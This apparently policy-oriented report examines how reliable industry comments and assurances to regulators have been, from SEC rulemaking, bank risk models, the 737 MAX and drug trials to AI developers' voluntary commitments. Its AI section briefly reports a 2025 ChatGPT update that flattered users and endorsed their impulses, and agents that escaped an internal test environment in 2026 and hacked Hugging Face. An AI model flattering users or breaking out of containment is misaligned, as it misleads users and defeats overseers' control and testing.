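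The SEC cited each letter 1.5 times on average, but linked it to a substantive change only about 0.16 times. In more than a third of those cases, the change went against the writer's position.

The SEC cited 61% of letters from listed companies, against 7% of letters from individuals. On average, a company letter was followed by 0.24 more changes in the writer's favour than against, while academics and unions saw slightly more changes against them than in their favour. The gap between companies and academics remained after Du and colleagues allowed for the length and quality of the letters.

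Some of that gap reflects the scoring. A letter gets a point when the SEC cites it and moves in its general direction, even if the SEC does not make the specific change requested. The SEC made 28 changes that favoured management and 13 that favoured shareholders, and 96% of company letters favoured management. Company letters would therefore tend to score well even if the SEC had loosened its rules for its own reasons.

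Du and colleagues also disagree with Carpenter and colleagues about why some letters succeed. Carpenter and colleagues credit the content of the letters, while Du and colleagues suggest that the SEC gives more weight to commenters who can afford to sue. Du's team had an AI model grade each letter's sophistication from 1 to 10. Letters with higher grades had more success, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took account of who had written them. Carpenter's team instead counted technical terms and legal citations, and neither measure can settle the question. An official can guard against both possibilities by reading a technical claim once with the sender's name covered.

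### Mass campaigns

Studies of individual letters usually exclude form letters, and this affects their findings. Du and colleagues excluded more than 400,000 form letters, 98% of which sided with shareholders.

In *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, Judge-Lord argues that form letters should be analysed together with the technical submissions of the groups that organise them. A campaign group may send a long legal comment and ask its supporters to write as part of the same effort. Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions and had research assistants grade how far each coalition got its way, from 2 (most of what it asked for) to −2 (the opposite). The sample consisted of 31 rules that had drawn a mass campaign and 45 that had not.

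Mass campaigns showed little sign of helping. Organisations' comments scored zero on average across the whole sample and −0.75 where a campaign was behind them. Groups may choose to campaign on rules they already expect to lose, so the lower score doesn't show that campaigns do harm. US agencies also have a legal reason to discount the number of comments. In response to several campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that it must decide on the facts and the law in the record.

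Supporting the proposal was the strongest predictor of success and was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher on the five-point scale. Final rules often match the draft, so a group that likes the draft "succeeds" when the draft doesn't change. An AI developer that endorses a light proposal and then sees it adopted counts as successful, though its letter may have had no effect.

A modest request can also succeed where a large coalition fails. In 2008 the EPA proposed to end a policy that let states and plants measure large particles of air pollution as a stand-in for fine ones. An industry-led coalition of 129 commenters opposed the change and mostly lost. Six state regulators asked only for time to adjust, and the EPA agreed.

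Unlike Yackee and Yackee, Judge-Lord found no advantage for coalitions led by business. Judge-Lord's sample leaned towards contentious rules, and the prominent rules Shapiro studied show no clear tilt towards business either, so public attention may reduce the advantage companies have on obscure ones. But Du and colleagues found that company influence on SEC rules was stronger for those with the largest consequences for governance.

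### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Nearly all of these studies compare a proposal with the final rule and look for comments that match the differences. A match does not show that the comments caused the change. In the invented example, the regulator gave assessors 60 days instead of 30, as seven commenters had asked. It may have done so because its own laboratory reported that a proper test takes seven weeks, but a researcher using this method would still attribute the change to the comments.

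The White House may also cause rules to change. Its Office of Management and Budget reviews major rules before agencies publish them, and interest groups can lobby there. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the office reviewed. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text that agencies submitted with the text after review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Rules were more likely to change when groups had lobbied, including when only business groups had, but not when only public interest groups had.

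Final rules go to this review after the comment period has closed. If a company fails to persuade an agency in writing but then succeeds at the White House, a study that compares the proposal with the published rule will count the result as a response to comments. The Center for Progressive Reform lists an earlier finding that rules were 29% more likely to change if outsiders had held meetings about them, but the meetings may not have caused the changes. Lobbyists ask for meetings about rules that are already in dispute, and reviewers may be more inclined to alter those rules anyway.

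Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies propose more than they want so that they can make concessions later and appear responsive. Du and colleagues reject this explanation for the SEC because share prices moved when it released its final rules, which should not have happened if investors had expected the concessions. The price movements show that investors were unsure of the outcome, but not whether the letters, the meetings or the commissioners' own views decided it.

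Comparing the proposed rule with the final rule does not reveal influence that came before the proposal. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) distinguishes agenda building, in which groups get something into a proposed rule, from agenda blocking, in which they keep something out. Suppose Company A had met officials in the spring and persuaded them to leave out a thirteenth obligation, a duty to report safeguard failures. The proposal would still have contained 12 obligations, and every percentage calculated from the table would be the same. The 84 informal industry contacts per rule that Wagner and colleagues counted at the EPA took place before the proposal.

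Campaign groups can also have this kind of influence. Judge-Lord notes that officials may anticipate public pressure while drafting, so a campaign can affect a rule before the campaign begins. According to the conclusion of the same research, when an agency had already addressed environmental justice in its proposal, rules with more comments were less likely to change on that subject, as would be expected if the agency had anticipated the scrutiny.

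Shapiro and Judge-Lord studied only proposals that became final, so their data leave out companies that achieved the greatest success available to them, persuading an agency to abandon a rule. Other rules have no comment period. In *Access Denied*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six US science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration. The agencies had skipped notice and comment for 182 of them.

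### Influence and capture

A commenter has influence if the rule would have been different without the comment. Regulatory capture means that the rules have come to benefit the industry instead of the public. Either can occur without the other. If an engineer at Company A shows that a proposed test gives false readings and the regulator corrects it, the engineer has influenced the rule and improved it. A captured regulator that drafts exactly what the industry wants will receive supportive comments and change nothing, so a study will record a change rate of zero.

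How often comments change the final rule is poor evidence for or against regulatory capture. Several of the studies do show businesses or wealthier organisations getting their way more often than others. Shapiro lists three possible explanations for such a pattern: businesses may have captured officials, they may simply send more useful information, or agencies may overstate their proposals because they expect business opposition. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what the rule should have been, which most of the studies lack.

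Du and colleagues provide the best evidence in this literature that lobbying by comment letter can defeat a rule's purpose, though they cover only 25 rules at one agency. They studied governance rules, which protect an identifiable group, the shareholders. When the SEC moved in management's favour and cited a company's letter, that company's shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market over the three days around the final rule. Shares in the companies whose letters did not succeed in this way rose by about 0.7%. Investors seem to have thought that the managers had gained at their expense. The method would not transfer to AI safety rules, because most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. Its share price could easily rise when a regulator weakens a necessary safeguard.

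Dwidar and Thomas (2024) studied one suspected route to regulatory capture, the revolving door between government jobs and lobbying. They compared comments from a representative sample of interest groups between 2000 and 2016 with the final rules and found no connection between revolving-door lobbyists and success. However, they measured success by the wording that final rules copied from comments, and a former official's advantage may lie in knowing whom to call.

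Firms in an industry can also disagree, and regulators may hear more from the larger ones. Carpenter and colleagues report that when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was writing limits on debit card fees, its officials held individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo but none with a small bank. The law exempted small banks, but their association feared that the limits would become the norm for all banks and asked for a separate scale of fees. The Federal Reserve did not adopt one. Officials who treat the views of three large AI developers as the industry's view of a rule may miss objections from smaller developers.

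None of these studies covers AI rules. Most American consultations on AI are requests for information, which contain no proposed text to compare with a final rule, so nobody could calculate a change rate for them. The drafts of the EU's code of practice can be compared, and the risk list changed after matching requests from Google and Microsoft. But the evidence linking the change to the requests is that they agree in timing and content, which is the same kind of evidence the American studies rely on. The unpublished minutes of the developers' workshops might show whether the requests caused the change.

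## How industry claims have held up in other regulated fields

Researchers who study influence rarely check whether the commenters were right. Officials can learn about this from industries that have given regulators assurances for decades, where researchers or investigators later compared the claims with what happened. Some false claims were honest errors, and many rested on a convenient assumption, a guess that suits the firm and that nobody inside it has much reason to test. Penalties can deter lying, but they do little to correct an assumption that a firm's own engineers believe.

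### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans need more capital. Since 2007, under the international standard Basel II, large banks in Germany have been able to estimate the risk themselves, using models that a supervisor has approved. A bank that reports a lower chance of default on a loan can hold less capital against it.

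Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to test how accurately banks estimated a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. When a company had borrowed from two banks, one loan could fall under the new system and the other under the old, although both banks were estimating the same chance of default.

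Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Losses on these loans were no lower than on loans where the estimates did not affect capital. If supervisors had used actual default rates, the capital that banks had to hold against loans under the new system would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

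Poor forecasting cannot easily explain the low estimates, because the same banks' estimates did not run low on loans where nothing depended on them. The banks also charged at least as much interest on the loans they reported as safer, so their lending staff seem to have accounted for a risk that the official figures left out. Estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when their loans switched systems, and the gap was widest on loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made the models worse. Convenient assumptions fit this pattern better than outright lying, since a model has thousands of parameters and nobody needs to enter a false one if staff question only the results that cost the bank money.

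The public authorities could have found the problem themselves, because the loan records came from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and comparing two banks' reports on the same borrower required no access to either bank's model. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) made a similar comparison among banks that shared a loan and found that those with less capital reported lower risk.

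A bank's risk estimates can be checked sooner for trading than for loans. Banks report a "value at risk" for their trading, and at the usual setting they should lose more than that amount on about one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often 16 large banks lost more than their reported value at risk between 2002 and 2013. The banks did so 0.54 times a quarter on average, slightly less often than the 0.63 expected from accurate estimates.

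On average the banks' claims were sound, and in calm years they were cautious, with 0.09 breaches a quarter up to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the rate rose to 1.52. Market turmoil explains part of the jump, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical swing in the data), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, so its estimates were less reliable when it had less capital to absorb losses.

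Regulators were already checking these figures by counting each bank's breaches over the past year, and they raised its capital requirement once there were five or more. But the penalty came late, so a bank short of money could report a low figure now and face the penalty when times were better. Banks that had just reached five breaches had almost five times as many in the next quarter as banks just below that threshold. Begley and colleagues argue that banks had less to lose once they had reached it. A bank with a bad model would also keep having breaches, but it is hard to see why models would suddenly get worse at exactly five.

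In a later review article, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler requirements such as a minimum leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of their risk. Treating safe and risky loans alike is a drawback, but it leaves the bank much less to estimate.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves US aircraft designs, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing. US law lets the agency appoint a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and it had done so for decades, over a period when flying on US airlines became very safe.

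Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a 2019 report. It found that Boeing had tested the tail movement in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it, so its test pilots never faced the other warnings that the failure sets off, including a shaking control column and airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed did face them, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

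Some people at Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, as FAA guidance assumed. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result. It later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. An international panel convened by the FAA found that information about the system had reached the agency in fragments, going to groups that were not in touch with one another.

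In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training airline crews would need. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The 737 MAX programme involved an untested assumption, a test result that the company kept to itself and, by Boeing's admission, deception. The untested assumption did the most damage, and an inspector who looked only for lies could have missed it.

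Testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a failed sensor would have exposed Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly. Regulators did run simulator sessions with crews from several countries before the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020. The FAA also did its own analysis after the first crash and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That decision again relied on pilots responding correctly.

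Investigators studied the 737 MAX because it crashed, so officials cannot use the case to estimate how often delegated safety analysis fails. It does show how a claim about a machine can depend on an unexamined assumption about people. A developer's statement that users will notice a model's mistakes also depends on such an assumption.

### What rules were going to cost

Researchers have checked predicted costs more often than other claims, but the predictions they checked were usually the regulator's rather than the industry's. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on environmental and workplace safety in the United States, with later studies of what firms spent. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

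Overestimates of total cost are a weaker reason to discount cost estimates than they seem, because total cost depends on both the price of each unit of pollution control and the amount of control achieved. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of unit costs were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs came in below the estimates largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had predicted. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), the discussion paper that preceded the study, gives an example. A consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend $91 million to meet OSHA's limits on fumes from coke ovens. They spent between $5 million and $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

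The evidence on industry's own cost estimates is more limited and less favorable. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 1980 consultants' study in which industry overestimated the capital costs of four out of five rules, while the EPA overestimated three. In 1997 Hart Hodges examined 12 rules, concentrating on industry estimates. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues object that some of those comparisons used a later forecast instead of actual spending.

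In 1994, car makers said low-emission technology would add $788 to the cost of a car in California. The state's air regulator estimated $114, and its survey four years later found $83. The regulator had written the rule itself, but even a large error in its survey would leave the industry's figure far too high. A more famous comparison is between industry's estimate of up to $1,500 a ton for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations and the price of a permit to emit a ton, which was about $150 by the late 1990s. Harrington and colleagues cite an economist who thought it fairer to compare a forecast of $250 with a price of about $125.

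Firms can overestimate the cost of a proposed rule in good faith. A company's analyst may quote the price of equipment already on the market, since there is little point in paying engineers to find a cheaper method for a rule that may never take effect. Once the rule takes effect, people look harder for better methods. US officials once expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and lost three. OSHA's own consultant called a proposed limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, infeasible. OSHA imposed it anyway, and within a year a company was selling a process that made compliance much easier. The industry spent roughly a quarter of the $1 billion in the most credible forecast.

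The procedure also pushes cost estimates up. If an agency's figure is too low, companies protest and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same reason to protest when the figure is too high. Agencies also get most of their cost data from the industry, so an official forecast may contain the industry's assumptions.

Simpson, an economist who worked at the EPA, argues that the usual evidence, the average ratio of forecast to actual cost, does not prove that regulators' estimates are biased. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best forecast is 100, which is right on average. But the ratio will be 2 half the time and two-thirds the other half, an average of 1.33, so an unbiased forecaster appears to overestimate by a third.

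Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Total cost is the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and the product of two uncertain quantities has a long upper tail, with many low outcomes and a few very high ones. In Simpson's simplest example, 59% of outcomes fall below the average, so an unbiased forecast, one equal to the average, would be too high 59% of the time.

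Simpson then compared agencies' cost forecasts with later costs for 18 rules in four countries. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would mean no bias. The slope was 0.95 and the intercept −0.09, and both differences were well within the margin of error. But individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much, so an agency that is right on average can still be badly wrong about a particular rule.

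This argument is a much weaker defense of industry's estimates, which Simpson did not test. If an unbiased forecast were too high 59% of the time, 12 overestimates in a row would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. Hodges did not choose the 12 rules at random, so the real odds are less extreme, but skewed costs alone are unlikely to explain the overestimates.

Regulators have also underestimated costs. The EPA predicted that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but these worked so poorly that a virus spread through the potato crop. The virus alone may have cost more than $100 million. The agency later allowed aldicarb again in some areas.

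A more recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and finds no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate costs. The agency had probably overestimated unit costs for four of the rules, at least for some firms, and underestimated them for at least two. The studies showed how estimates of total costs compared with actual costs in only three cases, and the estimates were too high in two and about right in the other. Two of the three reviewers work at the EPA and wrote some of the studies, but their account of the agency's mistakes is detailed and often unflattering.

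For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways the EPA had not expected. When it limited toxic fumes from painting cars, the agency assumed that most plants would install expensive equipment to capture them. Manufacturers changed the paint instead, and several had been working on this with their suppliers before the rule came out. The companies had the information that would have corrected the estimate, and they might have shared it if the agency had asked what they were developing.

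With renewable fuels, by contrast, the oil industry was right when it told the EPA that its targets were unrealistic. The agency expected factories to make large volumes of ethanol from grasses and crop waste, but they made hardly any. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the 2012 target because the agency had set its forecast to encourage production instead of predicting it.

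Total costs depend on how firms will comply, so an official should look for the method of compliance before considering the amount. Company A's claim of a six-month delay would change if outside assessors could start work while the company was still running its own tests.

### Research paid for by the maker

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and medical device research with research that had other funding. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. According to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often, though that finding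 rests on only six papers.

Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks for a badly run trial, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, could not explain the difference. A company can run a trial well but design it to favor its own drug, for instance by testing it against a weak dose of a rival. It may also be good at choosing which drugs to test, in which case some of the difference reflects better drugs. Industry-funded studies appeared to report harms no differently from other studies, which is evidence against the idea that companies distort everything they pay for. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not combine the papers that measured how much larger the reported benefits were. The review therefore gives officials no figure for how much to subtract from a company's result.

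Review articles, which summarise other people's studies, give a sponsor still more room to influence the conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking harms health. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it does not, compared with 13% of the rest. Differences in the quality of the articles did not explain the gap. An official who found these reviews cited in a company's comment would have done better to check the authors' industry ties than to count the references.

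Tobacco is the clearest case of an industry lying. In 2006 a federal judge found that the main US cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, including secondhand smoke. The proof came largely from the companies' internal documents, which regulators did not have when they first weighed the public claims.

### A regulator that reruns the analysis

The Food and Drug Administration checks a drug company's trial data itself instead of relying on the company's summary. The company must submit its trial plan and data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses using the measure of success the company chose beforehand. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics where the trials took place.

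In 2008, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's analysis. The published versions made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unfavorable trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA had the missing results because it asked companies for every trial, not just the ones they wanted to cite.

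When regulators check a company's claims, they often confirm them. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA reported in 2014 that, of 302 new drug applications submitted between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved half on the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually.

Drug review is expensive and slow. A company pays more than $4 million to file an application that includes clinical data, and the agency's standard target is to finish its review within ten months of accepting the application. In Sacks's study, 71 drugs that failed at first were later approved, after a median delay of 435 days. Some of those delays kept a useful medicine from patients, and others gave the company time to find the right dose or supply missing evidence.

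Checking a company's figures does not test its explanation of them. In 2000 a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx found far more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. The journal article reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and the FDA's files recorded 20, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA added a warning about the heart results to the label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. By then the FDA had had the correct figures for about four years, but nobody had run a trial that could refute Merck's explanation.

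### A starting point for each kind of claim

| Claim | Usual direction of error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's estimate of its own risk, where a lower figure lightens its obligations | Too low, especially when the firm is short of capital | Strong for banks: Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same borrowers, and Begley and colleagues compared estimates with losses |
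| A claim that people will notice and correct a failure | Too optimistic in the 737 MAX | Detailed on causes, but one case that investigators chose because it failed |
| Industry's estimate of what a rule will cost | Too high, often by more than double | Moderate: few studies, and nobody chose the rules at random |
| The regulator's estimate of what a rule will cost | Total cost too high more often than too low, with no clear direction for unit cost | Moderate and disputed: Simpson finds no proof of bias, but large errors both ways |
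| A claim that a standard is infeasible | Wrong for vinyl chloride, right for fuel from crop waste | Weak: single cases |
| Company-funded research on its own product | Favours the product | Strong on direction for drugs and devices, weak on size |
| A selection of published trials | Benefits too large, by about a third for antidepressants | Strong for that group of drugs, because the FDA held the full results |

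## How AI developers' assurances have held up so far

The record on AI developers goes back only about three years, and no public body holds files that would settle most disputes the way the FDA's files did for antidepressants. The evidence is a few scorecards, some incidents, press reports and the testimony of former staff. Developers have at least partly kept many of their promises. The worst documented failure came from an assumption about testing that nobody outside the company had checked.

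### Scoring the voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 on how far their public behaviour matched their promises.

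OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places, all with at least 66%. Companies that signed earlier scored higher than those that signed later. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The scores reflect only what firms had disclosed, so some of the 11 companies that scored zero on securing their model weights may have had excellent security but published no account of it. Large firms also have more staff to write reports, which can raise their scores, so OpenAI's 83% is better evidence of openness than of good conduct.

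The wording of the commitments also made some of them hard to break. The first seven companies limited their model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning the best models available. If "current" refers to July 2023, these promises cover nearly every leading model since, but if the frontier moves with each new release, they don't apply to a company slightly behind its rivals.

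Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much room for interpretation such wording leaves. The companies had promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google explained that the release had been experimental, a category the commitments do not mention.

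At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Twenty companies eventually signed. Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check, but eight of the companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

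In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to grade the 12 frameworks that did appear. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 52%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The more serious finding for a regulator is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them.

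A low grade for a company's framework is not evidence that the company broke a promise. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, and a strict one gives it more commitments to break. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI was free to do this, but a regulator relying on the older text would have lost part of that assurance.

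### What "rigorous testing" covered

OpenAI told the House of Lords committee in December 2023 that it rigorously tests any new system before release. Five months later it released GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and quoted an unnamed employee as saying "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful for OpenAI's teams but that the company had not cut corners. Neither side disputed that the tests took place. They disagreed over whether the process was good enough, and the word "rigorous" is too vague to settle that.

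The failure of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is less disputed, because OpenAI documented it itself. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's review, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI had tested the update and asked people for their views, much as it had told the Lords it would, but still released a faulty product.

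A developer that offers a government its test results also implies that the tests are contained, so that nothing a model does in them can affect anyone else. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, and Anthropic later disclosed containment problems in its own test environments.

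OpenAI assured the Lords that its testing before release provided protection. At Hugging Face the testing caused the harm, and a rule that applied only from release would not have covered it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

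The incident also made MPs doubt the voluntary approach. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what companies had to report about such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* found that the UK still had no mandatory incident reporting. The US government's AI task force had already announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

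### Warnings and forecasts that were partly right

Developers can also overstate danger, though outside testing supported Anthropic's concern about its Claude Mythos model. In April 2026 the company held the model back from general release because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week the institute published an evaluation and warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

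Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review confirmed Anthropic's warning of a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, so that part of Anthropic's warning remained unproven.

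A model that finds flaws helps defenders who can repair them, but one that is much better at exploiting flaws makes every unrepaired flaw more dangerous, including those defenders already know about. If Mythos improved mainly at exploiting flaws, there is still a case for restricting it, but giving it to defenders first helps less than it seems to.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate such risks. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model, and it can support rules that burden smaller rivals more. But Anthropic's warning cost it sales, because it restricted Mythos, and a warning deserves more trust when it costs the company money.

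Assurances about biological weapons have more often become outdated than been proved false. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial that found GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". By July 2025 it was applying its safeguards for "High" biological capability to a new product, ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. An official who quoted the GPT-4 result that summer would have been accurately describing an obsolete model. Anthropic warned the White House of "concerning improvements" in March 2025, and two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, also as a precaution.

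Meta's forecast to NTIA that open models would match and exceed closed ones was too optimistic. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. But with a gap that small, Meta's argument against limits on open release still largely holds, especially since Chinese developers are releasing more and more downloadable models, as *Guardrails for growth* notes.

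### Access for British testers

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. By May 2024 the Commons science committee had found that the institute could not access some of these models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused and to report its reasons, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

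The arrangement then worked for some time. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before release.

In early September 2026, for the first time, Anthropic brought out a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it had not given the institute to test, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most capable models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US officials had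 tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would immediately confirm the request, but a British official did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with what happened in April, when the institute published its Mythos evaluation within a week, unless American testers had already finished their work. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

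The White House dropped its request in October. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep testing models before release, and was "very confident" it would get the latest ones. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

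Anthropic and OpenAI promised the British government access, but the promise failed because a more powerful government asked them to suspend that access. Nothing in this record shows that either company lied. An official who accepts a voluntary promise should therefore ask who else could stop the company from keeping it.

In November the Commons committee recommended giving the institute a legal power to demand models. That power would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the American request, but it would not have removed the problem, because they would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

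### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The day after Narayan's announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned a panel of former staff of AI developers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI (witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). An hour later it heard from senior policy staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and put the first panel's evidence to them, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

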